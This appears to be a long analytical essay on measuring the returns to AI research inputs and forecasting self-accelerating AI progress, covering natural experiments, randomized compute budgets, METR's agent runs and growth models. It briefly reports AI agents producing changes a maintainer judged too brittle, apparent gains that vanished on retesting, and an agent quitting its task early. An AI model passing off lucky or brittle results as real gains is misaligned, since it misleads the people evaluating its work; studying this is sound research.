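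A government order in June 2026 may provide a cleaner test for researchers outside the laboratories. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. The models' ability to find security flaws reportedly prompted the order, so as a test of Anthropic's own research, the order has the same weakness as the pauses.

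For a Danish university group that used one of these models to write code for its experiments, however, the date had nothing to do with how promising its work was. An analyst could compare groups that had relied on Anthropic's models with groups that had used a competitor's. Records of software changes often show when an AI system wrote the code, so they could identify both kinds of group. This comparison would measure the effect of losing an AI research assistant, an input that headcounts don't include. The effect might be small if most groups switched to another model within days.

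### Visa lotteries and grants of compute

It is easier to argue that an input was assigned at random when an official lottery decided who got it. The United States limits the number of new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreign staff, and for years it drew the winners at random when applications exceeded the limit. Foreign researchers are an important input to AI research. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites studies of top AI papers that found that authors originally from China contributed at least as much to American AI output as authors from the United States.

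The lottery affects a large laboratory too little to be a useful natural experiment. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enters 100 applicants, each with a one in three chance. It can expect 33 winners, and the actual number will typically differ from that by about five, or 0.5 percent of its researchers. If staff account for a third of research input and λ is 0.4, that difference would change the growth rate of A by about 0.06 percent.

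A start-up with ten researchers and one applicant in the visa lottery gains 10 percent more staff if the applicant wins. The analyst could regress each start-up's progress on its number of researchers, using the lottery result as the instrument. But if the logarithm of start-ups' growth rates has a standard deviation of 1, the analyst would need about 12,000 such start-ups to estimate the effect of staff with a standard error of 0.2. The number would be higher in practice because some applicants who lose can keep working on a student visa or from another country.

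It might be easier to follow individual researchers. The Carnegie Endowment updated a dataset on 675 researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2019 to see whether those from China had returned there. An analyst who added visa records could compare the later work of visa lottery winners and losers. This would show how moving to the United States affects a researcher, but it would not measure λ directly because the effect includes the benefit of better-funded colleagues.

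Grants of compute are more promising because they can greatly change a small group's research input. Public programmes such as America's National AI Research Resource give academics computing time, and cloud companies give credits to universities and start-ups. If a grant doubles a group's compute and half the applicants get one, about 200 groups would give the same standard error of 0.2, or about 20 if the grant raises compute tenfold.

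Most grants are not random. A committee usually picks the best proposals, and a cloud company has reason to favour start-ups that may become large customers. An analyst could compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as Azoulay and colleagues did for medical research, or a programme could draw lots among proposals with nearly equal scores. The regression would be

log(growth rate of A) = score effect + λ × (log compute) + u

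with the award as the instrument for compute. The score effect compares only applicants whom the reviewers rated about equally. If staff numbers stay the same, the coefficient measures the effect of compute alone, so it would be smaller than the λ for all research input.

A tenfold grant could also lead a group to train larger models instead of making small ones more efficient, and the grant would then appear to slow progress in A. A programme could reduce this problem by asking every applicant, successful or not, to report the compute needed to reach an agreed level of performance on the same task. It would also have to ask unsuccessful applicants whether they found compute elsewhere. The results would apply to academic groups working at small scale, where Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable algorithms save much less compute.

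The table compares the candidates on all four questions.

| Event | Change in research input | Timing unrelated to research promise? | Other routes to measured progress | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on China | Probably large, but smuggling and stockpiling obscure it | Partly in 2022; no for the H20 restriction | Research shifts toward efficiency; adoption of American methods | Papers, forks and chip estimates; no yearly efficiency by company |
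| Chip and memory shortages | Uncertain, because companies can move chips from customers to research | No if demand caused the shortage | Shift toward methods that need fewer chips | Sales figures; little on research use |
| Power limits and the Texas pause | Little at first, possibly more after two or three years | Mostly | Laboratories may change their plans in advance | Planned sites; no published research use |
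| ChatGPT's release | Very large | No, except in areas whose own prospects did not change | Rivals learned which methods worked | Funding data; little on research input |
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Short and partial | No | Staff moved to safeguards or other projects | Internal records only |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Possibly large for dependent users, unless they switched | Yes for most outside users | Few, if users of competing models were otherwise similar | Public code records |
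| Visa lotteries | Tiny for large laboratories, about 10 percent for some start-ups | Yes | Few for companies; better colleagues for individuals | Visa records, which an analyst would have to link to research |
| Compute grants and cloud credits | Large for small groups | Yes with a lottery; nearly so at a cut-off | Groups may choose different projects | Scores and usage, if programmes release them |

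## Controlled experiments on research inputs

A laboratory can run its own experiment, instead of waiting for a natural one, by drawing lots to decide how many chips each team gets. Teams with promising ideas or successful earlier work are then no more likely than others to get extra chips. In the two-equation model, φ and ψ are both zero across the teams, so all the variation in input comes from z and the bias δ disappears. Comparing teams that got more chips with teams that got fewer then gives the effect of the chips, even if nobody can measure how promising each project was.

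### Random budgets for research teams

Ho and Whitfill propose several experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. A laboratory could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much software progress each makes. It could check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. It could also vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much of what analysts call software progress comes from better data.

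The random budgets would show how much a shortage of chips slows research. In a simple model where compute accounts for two thirds of research input, Ho and Whitfill calculate that automating the researchers without adding chips would cut the effective r to a third of its usual value, which would bring all their estimates of r below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomizing both staff and experimental compute, because estimates from relative prices have not established how easily one can replace the other. They consider this experiment expensive. Using AI agents instead of human staff would be cheaper, and the manager survey mentioned earlier would be cheapest.

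An example with invented numbers shows how the full version would work. A laboratory sets up 60 teams and asks each to reduce the compute needed to train a small language model to a fixed loss. By lot, 20 teams get four researchers and 100 chips, 20 get four researchers and 400 chips, and 20 get 16 researchers and 400 chips. After three months, the average improvement in A is 10 percent in the group with the fewest resources, 15 percent in the group with extra chips only, and 18 percent in the group with more of both. Converting the improvements to logarithmic growth gives

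effect of compute alone = ln(ln 1.15 / ln 1.10) / ln 4 ≈ 0.28

λ = ln(ln 1.18 / ln 1.10) / ln 4 ≈ 0.40

Compute therefore accounts for about 70 percent of research input. If the logarithm of the teams' growth rates has a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95 percent interval for λ runs from about 0.2 to 0.6.

At $2 per chip-hour and $150 per hour of staff time, this experiment would cost about $116 million, only about half a percent of what OpenAI spent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the press figures. The laboratory might have done this research anyway, so the net loss is whatever it gives up by ignoring its managers' judgment for three months.

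Teams may not use all the compute they are offered. If teams offered 400 chips used only 300 on average, the estimated effect of compute would be 0.35 instead of 0.28. The analyst should still compare the groups as the lottery formed them, using the offer as an instrument for the chips used. Comparing teams by the chips they actually used would bring back the original bias, because teams with good ideas would use more of their allowance.

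### AI agents in place of staff

An experimenter can start many copies of an AI agent from the same point, give them different budgets and make sure none remembers an earlier attempt. In July 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, measured how agents' results change with their budget. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

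METR ran six AI models as agents, starting from the record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own computation and on experiments. METR then retested their solutions, since an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. The contest's maintainer judged some of the latter two models' changes too brittle to accept. Without those changes, about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's remained.

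METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1 percent. Opus 4.8 was more cost-effective than people up to a total spend of about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 up to about $2,300. METR calls this crossover point the expenditure horizon. It depends heavily on the estimate for human contributors. If they needed $1,000 per 1 percent, both horizons would be below $200. At $10,000, the horizons would be $14,400 for Opus 4.8 and $9,400 for GPT-5.5.

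The agents' returns fell quickly. For the newer models, each doubling of spending brought roughly the same extra speedup, so an additional dollar bought about half as much each time total spending doubled. If each doubling added 0.3 percent and returns fell only because A had risen, β would have to be about 230, which is implausibly high. The agents were probably running out of improvements they could find, but people were not, since the human record in July was ahead of anything the agents had produced.

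The human data suggest a β near zero. Contributors seem to have needed about the same number of hours for each 1 percent improvement while the training time halved from three minutes to 1.5. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Under METR's formula, a β of 0.5 would have raised the hours needed per 1 percent by only about 41 percent over this halving. That increase would be hard to detect because the hours come from interviews with two contributors and rough estimates generated by an AI model. Contributors also chose when to work on the contest, so they may have put in more hours when they had their best ideas.

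These runs do not give a value for λ. METR tracked the gains within one long run per model instead of assigning budgets at random. An agent with only $1,000 might choose different experiments from one that is spending the first $1,000 of $10,000. Experiments also made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so the results reflect the combined effects of the agents' labour and compute.

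Agents may also be poor substitutes for people in an experiment of this kind. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, observes that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Doubling the agents' budget may therefore achieve little where doubling the human staff would achieve a lot. The experiment's result would be a poor guide to human research, but a better one to research that AI systems do alone.

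*Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks that make AI software run faster, includes a test of how best to use a fixed number of chip-hours. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each worked on six tasks, either in one long run or in two or four shorter runs, of which only the best counted. The long run won nine of the 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. On the smallest tasks, which involve single operations, the best of four short runs did about as well as the long one. Extra chips help most when researchers can use them in parallel and still learn from each result. A value of λ estimated from small, separate tasks may therefore be too high for work on large systems.

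The measured rate of AI progress also depends on the choice of outcome. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked AI models and human experts to design experiments for eight research tasks, with 40 hours on one H100 for each attempt. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in programming skill did not affect the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the 95 percent interval for this advantage runs from 1.15-fold to 4.37-fold. Since December 2025, the leading models' compute advantage has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months.

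These two trends can differ so much because scores rise slowly late in a run. A model that takes 20 hours to match the expert's final score has a twofold advantage in compute, even if its own final score is only 5 percent higher. An experiment to estimate λ should measure compute savings, since A is defined by them.

The tools for a randomized test already exist. In *RSIGym* (2026), a software environment for AI research agents, the experimenter sets the total budget and can change it without changing the rest of the set-up. The agent can see its balance, and the software stops all paid work when the money runs out. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends fixing the budget levels, stopping rules and permitted retries in advance and, where possible, hiding the budgets from the people who judge the results. Without such controls,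 gains from a better method can look the same as gains from higher spending, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns.

However, agents don't always use all the resources they are given. In two trials described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they used less than half of their budgets for running AI models. One agent stopped seven hours before its deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected its paper again. METR prompted its agents to continue for this reason.

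### Asking managers

Suppose managers who answer the survey that Cunningham and colleagues suggest expect 5 percent more progress with twice the researchers, 15 percent more with twice the compute, and 32 percent more with both. The last answer implies that λ is about 0.4, because 1.32 is about 2 to the power of 0.4. The other two show how well researchers and compute substitute for each other. If their shares of research input stayed constant, the separate gains would multiply to the joint gain, but 1.05 × 1.15 is 1.21, less than 1.32. Each input therefore adds more when the other grows too. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, were constant, it would be about 0.3.

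Managers' answers may contain the same bias as the historical data. If a laboratory has usually given more people to projects that were already going well, its managers will have seen large teams succeed and may credit team size for the success. Their guesses may also be imprecise, because self-reported estimates of how much AI speeds up technical work range from 1.4-fold to about fourfold. A laboratory could check how accurate its managers are by asking them to predict the result of a small randomized test before the test is run.

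### Small models and large ones

Experiments on small models are much cheaper, but their results may not apply to the largest ones. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, at the University of Chicago's XLab. They trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding known improvements to a standard design. They measured how much compute each version needed to match the standard model's loss, and expressed the result as a ratio. A ratio of 2 means the version needed half as much compute as the standard model, and a ratio below 1 means it needed more.

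| Change to the standard model | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (keeps signals in the network at a steady scale) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the positions of words) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (uses chip memory more efficiently) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three of the above | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when relating words) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
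| Sparse attention (relates each word to fewer others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention help at any scale, while the other two changes need more compute before they help. The first conclusion seems to conflict with the drop in the combined gain, which falls by almost half when the model roughly doubles in size. At that rate, the gain would vanish with about one more doubling, yet developers still use these methods or close relatives in far larger models. Short training may explain the drop, since each model trained for only 50,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 in full training.

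The results for sparse attention are also inconsistent. At the larger size, the sparse-attention model reached a loss of 3.418, better than the standard model's 3.542. Under the paper's rule, its value should therefore be above 1, not the published 0.96. If the losses are correct, they support the claim that sparse attention helps more at larger scales more strongly than the published value does.

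*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the XLab researchers, attributes perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative historical gain to methods that need large amounts of compute. This figure comes from the team's reading of the literature, not its tests. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few laboratories can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many benefits that smaller tests would miss.

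If improvements shrink at larger scale, λ is not necessarily biased. If every team lost half of its logarithmic gain in a larger model, the ratio between the groups, and therefore λ, would stay the same. The estimate would be wrong if the teams with more chips found improvements that lasted better. The laboratory could check this by retesting each group's best ideas in larger models. At the largest scale, each test would need a full training run, which, as Ho and Whitfill point out, very few organisations can afford.

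### From one project to a whole field

Even a perfectly run three-month experiment measures only a short-run λ. Teams that suddenly get four times as many chips may have no software for managing that many experiments, so they might do much better after a year. They may also have a list of good ideas that they lacked the compute to test, in which case the early gains would overstate what continued funding could achieve.

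When teams duplicate each other's work, the experiment's result overstates how much extra chips would speed up a whole field. If all 20 teams with extra chips discover the same method, each counts as having made 15 percent progress, but the laboratory has only one new method. Analysts could estimate the loss from duplication by combining the teams' discoveries and measuring the total improvement for groups of different sizes.

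Shared ideas can instead make the estimated effect of compute too small. Suppose the teams with 100 chips in the invented example copy enough from the better-equipped teams to improve by 12.5 percent instead of 10. The estimate then falls from 0.28 to 0.12, even though the extra chips have benefited more people. Keeping the teams apart would prevent this, but the experiment would then miss the benefits that one team's research brings to others.

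The experiment also provides almost no information about β. After three months, the teams with extra chips are only about 4.5 percent ahead. If β is 0.5, that lead would slow their progress by about 2 percent, which is far too little to detect. A laboratory could estimate β by randomly assigning teams with equal staff and chips to improve either an old or a recent version of an algorithm, then comparing how fast each group improves it.

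Such a test needs researchers who don't know how the field developed. When METR started agents from a NanoGPT record set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 applied later improvements from its training data. Progress from the older version would then look too easy, and the estimate of β would be too high. A new, unpublished task would avoid this problem, but it would have no older version until people or agents had spent months improving it.

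## What a biased estimate does to forecasts of self-accelerating AI research

Some forecasts do not need an unbiased estimate of r. Suppose efficiency and research input have both tripled every year, and an analyst wants to predict next year's efficiency. If investors and laboratories keep responding to progress as they have so far, the analyst can extend the trend without separating the effect of research on progress from the effect of progress on research, because both effects will continue as before.

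The trend becomes unreliable when something changes how research input is decided. Suppose a government limits chips and hiring so that research input grows only 1.7-fold a year, half its former rate on a logarithmic scale. If r is 1, efficiency growth will eventually also fall to about 1.7-fold a year. If r is 0.5 and something other than research produced the rest of the past gain, efficiency will still grow about 2.3-fold a year. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

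Forecasts of self-accelerating AI research always involve such a change. They predict what will happen when AI systems do the work that people do now. Research input would then depend directly on A, as well as on what investors will pay for.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI capabilities speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Better AI systems then have to raise research input by themselves. The condition is

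r × (rise in research input per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

ECI rises by 6.5 points when A rises 2.7-fold. Multiplying 6.5 by the rise in research input per point gives the percentage rise in research input that follows a one percent rise in A. This percentage resembles φ, except that the extra input comes from more useful AI systems rather than extra money. If it is above 1 when multiplied by r, the extra research more than makes up for the increasing difficulty.

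If we use the growth ratio of 1 as the estimate of r, the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15 per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues consider the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in a survey. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is (ln 4)/16, or about 0.09 per point, which is below the threshold.

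The table shows how this conclusion depends on r. The last two columns give the left side of the condition, first with the fourfold gain and then with a twofold gain.

| True r | Threshold per ECI point | Strength with a fourfold gain | Strength with a twofold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 1.8 | 0.085 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.13 | 0.56 |

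If the fourfold gain were real, an r of about 1.8 would reverse the conclusion that research is not yet accelerating itself. Such a value is plausible, since published growth rates for efficiency and research input allow a ratio as high as 2.2. If money followed promising research and pushed the estimate of r up, correcting the bias would strengthen the conclusion. The conclusion could be wrong only if the true r is above 1, for example because laboratories worked hardest when progress was difficult, which would have pushed the estimate down.

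Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and with gains of that size, r would have to be at least 3.6 to meet the condition. The fourfold figure also describes only engineers' work, but research needs chips too. If staff make up a third of research input, quadrupling their productivity raises total input only about 1.6-fold, and r would have to be above 5.

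However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest gains would be about 0.17 per point, enough to pass the threshold if r is 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing. So do Chan and colleagues, who report that AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

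The slope of 6.5 may also be too high. It comes from a regression of ECI scores on training compute across models. If laboratories with better algorithms also trained larger models, the estimate has the selection problem that Whitfill described. If the true slope were 4, the threshold at an r of 1 would rise to 0.25.

Spending shares offer a check that doesn't rely on surveys. By this method, the rise in research input per ECI point is 0.15 to 0.3 times the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. If r is 1, that share would have to exceed 51 percent with a multiplier of 0.3. With a multiplier of 0.15, even a laboratory that spent its whole research budget on running models would fall just short. The estimates behind these multipliers are old and come from separate studies, so they are a rough guide at best.

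### How quickly progress would speed up

Under full automation, with research input rising in proportion to A, the condition for accelerating progress is that r exceeds 1. Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would then accelerate.

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months and 8.5 doublings.

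This result is very sensitive to λ. Suppose money followed promising research and the true λ is 1.11, with β unchanged. Then r is 1.1 instead of 1.4, and progress still accelerates, but a tenfold increase in pace takes about five years and 33 doublings of efficiency. That is about a ten-billion-fold improvement, compared with about 360-fold in the original calculation, and efficiency might well reach a physical limit first. If the true λ were 0.95, progress would slow down from the start, but an estimate about 47 percent too high could still produce a forecast of explosive progress within two years.

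Chan and colleagues list other reasons for caution. Existing estimates measure how efficiently developers train models, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently it runs them. Economists have checked the law of motion against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than the growth it has to describe here. On the other hand, a more capable model might do research that no number of weaker ones could. If so, doubling A would more than double effective research input.

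### Counting money and research separately

Even if AI's direct contribution to research is too weak to sustain an acceleration, the money it brings in could make up the difference. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the two effects separately. In their technological loop, research and automation in one sector, such as software, make research in other sectors more productive. In their economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce a singularity (infinite growth in finite time) within six years.

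Cunningham and colleagues apply this framework to a single economy or company. If we leave out training data, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

r × a + φ + r × φ × s > 1

Here a is the percentage by which research input rises when a one percent rise in A makes AI systems more useful. With the fourfold gain, a is 0.56. For this calculation, φ is the percentage rise in the stock of chips that the resulting revenue pays for, and s is computing's share of research input.

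The first term is the condition already described. The standalone φ represents larger training runs. One percent more training compute improves a model about as much as one percent more A, so it also brings in enough revenue for φ percent more chips, some of which go into the next training run. The last term covers chips the laboratory uses for research.

Suppose φ is 0.5 and s is two thirds. If r is 1, the terms are 0.56, 0.50 and 0.33. They add up to about 1.4, so progress accelerates. Now suppose half of the measured growth in algorithmic efficiency appeared only because revenue had paid for larger training runs. Then the true r is 0.5 and the total is 0.95, so progress does not accelerate. The total of 1.4 includes the gains from larger training runs twice, once as a return to research and again in φ.

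The same mistake can occur if investors' good timing has inflated the estimate of r. When the forecaster multiplies this r by φ, the investors' response raises the forecast twice. If laboratories instead spent more in difficult years, the estimate of r would be too low and the combined loops would look too weak.

The size of φ matters at least as much as r. Revenue figures suggest a φ near 1, but nobody has shown that the relationship behind them is causal. If it were, the economic loop through training compute would be on the threshold even if research had no effect. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet calibrated this version of the condition. They expect the wider economic loops to work more slowly than the technological one.

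Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also treats the loops separately. It gives a chance of about 50 percent that the software loop alone would sustain accelerating progress, 65 percent for improvements in chip technology and 80 percent for expanding chip production. Holding the stock of chips fixed removes the chip production loop, so a forecaster who used a historical trend that included growing chip production would be too optimistic about software alone.

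### If computing power grows more slowly

A slowdown in the growth of computing power would test how much progress depends on investment. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies such a slowdown using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

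In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, and experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research. They assume that both kinds of compute grow at the same rate. Once growth has settled down,

growth of time horizon = b × (1 + r) × growth of compute

The coefficient b, which they estimate at about 0.45, is the percentage rise in the time horizon from one percent more training compute. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and r is the effect of better algorithms from more experiments. If the growth of compute halves, so does the growth of the time horizon, whatever the values of b and r.

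Whitfill and colleagues combined this rule with OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of its computing power slows from about 2028. AI systems would then complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Milestones that were due later on the old trend are delayed more, because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after the slowdown.

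They tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes use the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation in time horizons within the families, or 95 percent after an adjustment for the balance between model size and data. This is fairly good evidence that more training compute lengthens time horizons, because comparing models within a family largely removes differences in algorithms. They did not test whether more experimental compute produces better algorithms, which is where reverse causality could cause the largest errors.

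Suppose compute mostly followed progress, and algorithms would have improved just as fast without the extra experiments. With their r of 0.95, better algorithms account for about 49 percent of the growth in the time horizon. Halving the growth of compute would then affect only the other 51 percent, so the time horizon would grow about 26 percent more slowly, rather than 50 percent more slowly as in the original model. A milestone four years away on the old trend would arrive after about 5.4 years instead of eight.

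The accuracy of a forecast based on the historical relationship also depends on why compute growth slows. If investors cut spending because research has become disappointing, slower compute growth is a sign of slower progress, and the relationship may predict well even if compute had little effect on algorithms. But it could greatly exaggerate the delay to progress if research is going well and a power shortage holds up new data centres. We cannot tell from OpenAI's projections alone which of these to expect.

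Adding human researchers to the model changes the answer only slightly. If their numbers keep growing while compute growth halves, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that the time horizon grows about 45 percent more slowly. Allowing for diminishing returns to training compute has a much larger effect, lengthening the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

Laboratories might also respond to a chip shortage by working harder on algorithms. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its original study of time horizons, METR expects limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, but thinks more investment in algorithms would partly compensate. Assuming strict proportionality rules out this compensation.

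The historical trend has also changed since these forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the time horizon doubles steadily about every seven months, but Chan and colleagues estimate that it has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continued, tasks of several months would be within reach by mid-2028. The dates of 2029 and 2033 are therefore probably too late, and proportionality is in doubt unless the growth rate of compute more than doubled too. The model also cannot show whether AI research will accelerate itself, because it leaves AI labour out of research input, which rules out self-acceleration from the start.

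### Whether r is known well enough to act on

Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but think it is strong enough to justify urgent preparation. Laws and safeguards can take years to put in place, and progress might speed up within months of full automation, so governments that waited for a precise estimate could be too late. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one. That figure depends on historical estimates of r and is no more reliable than they are.

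Cunningham and colleagues are more reluctant to forecast. They describe their calibration as very rough and want laboratories to keep measuring how much each new model adds to research. They also cite a 2025 survey on whether effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave it 8 percent.

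Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, doubts that rapid progress is a useful warning sign of self-accelerating research. His model compares how much a gain in capability raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. Extra money or chips can speed up progress without changing that ratio, so a laboratory with a growing budget may seem to be improving itself when investors are paying for the acceleration. A real feedback loop can also pass the threshold for self-acceleration before anyone notices, because its effects take time to work through each new generation of models. According to Burtsev, current tests of AI research skills do not identify the causal effect of better models on later research.

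He adds that measurements from a single laboratory can miss part of the loop. Suppose two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, with a ratio of 1.1. An estimate based only on Anthropic's staff and models would leave out what Anthropic and its competitors learn from each other.

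Some policies require more certainty about r than others. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. Such a rule would be useful whether r is 0.8 or 1.5, and it would help analysts estimate r. A limit on chips is harder to evaluate because its benefits depend on how much it would slow progress. In the example above, halving the growth of compute could slow the growth of time horizons by 50 percent or by only about 25 percent.
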